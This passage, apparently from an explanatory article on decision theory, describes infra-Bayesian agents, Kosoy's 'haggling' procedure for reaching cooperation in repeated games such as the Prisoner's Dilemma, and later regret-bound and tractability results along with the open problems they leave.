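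Agents with different priors have to agree on whose beliefs count, as well as on F. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 units after a coin toss. One is 90% sure of heads and the other is 90% sure of tails. If the score uses each agent's own prior for its own payoff, the best joint policy is a bet in which whoever predicts correctly takes everything. Each agent expects 9 units from the bet, instead of the 5 from an equal split. Updateless agents would honour the bet, although one of them is certain to end up with nothing. But if one agent uses its own prior to judge both payoffs, it expects 9 units for itself and 1 for the other, and many rules would reject the bet.

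### Agents that lower their demands

In all these proposals, the agents need to have something in common from the start. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, hopes that general-purpose learners could reach good outcomes with much less in common. Her infra-Bayesian agents are like the one that Aryal and colleagues tested on Newcomb's problem. Each hypothesis in such an agent's prior describes only part of the world, using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges a policy by its worst expected result over that set. It can therefore learn that another player rewards cooperation, for instance, without a full model of that player. In repeated problems with predictors, these agents mostly learn to do as well as an agent that follows functional decision theory.

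In *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, a LessWrong discussion, Kosoy expected infra-Bayesian agents in repeated games to reach outcomes that are nearly Pareto efficient and give each player more than it could guarantee itself. Their priors would determine which of these outcomes they reach. Kosoy added that the full proof was unwritten and that the result needed assumptions nobody fully understood yet.

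*Infra-Bayesian haggling* develops the idea for a simplified agent, whose hypotheses specify only which acts the other players might choose at each point. The agent works as follows:

1. List the hypotheses that fit everything seen so far.
2. Keep the ones that promise the highest payoff.
3. Pick one of these at random, according to the prior.
4. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis until something happens that it rules out. Then return to step 1.

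In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents start with the hypothesis that the other always cooperates, which would give each a payoff of 5. They both defect, so the hypothesis fails at once, and they move on to hypotheses with lower payoffs. Under some of these, if the agent plays a certain sequence of moves, like a password, the other will then cooperate for as long as the agent does. If both agents finish such a sequence at the same time, each confirms the other's hypothesis and they go on cooperating.

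The outcome depends on how quickly each agent lowers its demands. Agents with similar priors are likely to end up cooperating most of the time. If one lowers its demands slightly faster, the other defects against it in some of the rounds. If one lowers them much faster, it may fall back on the hypothesis that anything can happen and defect, in which case both probably get a payoff of 1.

The post proves that a sufficiently patient agent earns at least the payoff that any true hypothesis in its prior guarantees, whatever the other agents do. For two agents, the post only conjectures that either they end up close to a Pareto optimal outcome, or one of them gets no more than it could have guaranteed itself while the other best-responds. In a review of the post, Kosoy called the argument for convergence informal and wrote that there was not yet even a rigorous conjecture. With three or more players,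 some can form a coalition and stop haggling once their own demands are met, and the result may not be Pareto optimal.

Later theorems have strengthened the single-agent results. They concern regret, which is how far an agent's total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed itself if it had known the true hypothesis. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves that regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T in two important settings. The average shortfall per round is therefore about ten times smaller after a million rounds than after ten thousand. One of the settings is equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game, where equilibrium selection is not a problem because all equilibria have the same payoffs.

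Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found an efficient algorithm with the same √T growth for a class of problems with linear rewards and constraints. They also show that several small generalisations of this class are NP-hard. Neither paper proves that two such learners reach a Pareto efficient outcome when their interests only partly conflict. Kosoy and Pathak also say that the grain-of-truth problem is still open. This is the problem of finding a natural set of strategies that contains its own learners.

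Kosoy hopes to extend haggling to games that agents play only once, with the rounds taking place in the agents' reasoning. Agents that meet a new opponent each time are a harder case, even if they can inspect each other's memories. Two agents that find a good outcome can't repeat it, because they part after one round. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* concludes that reaching Pareto optimal outcomes in such a population would require a new idea.
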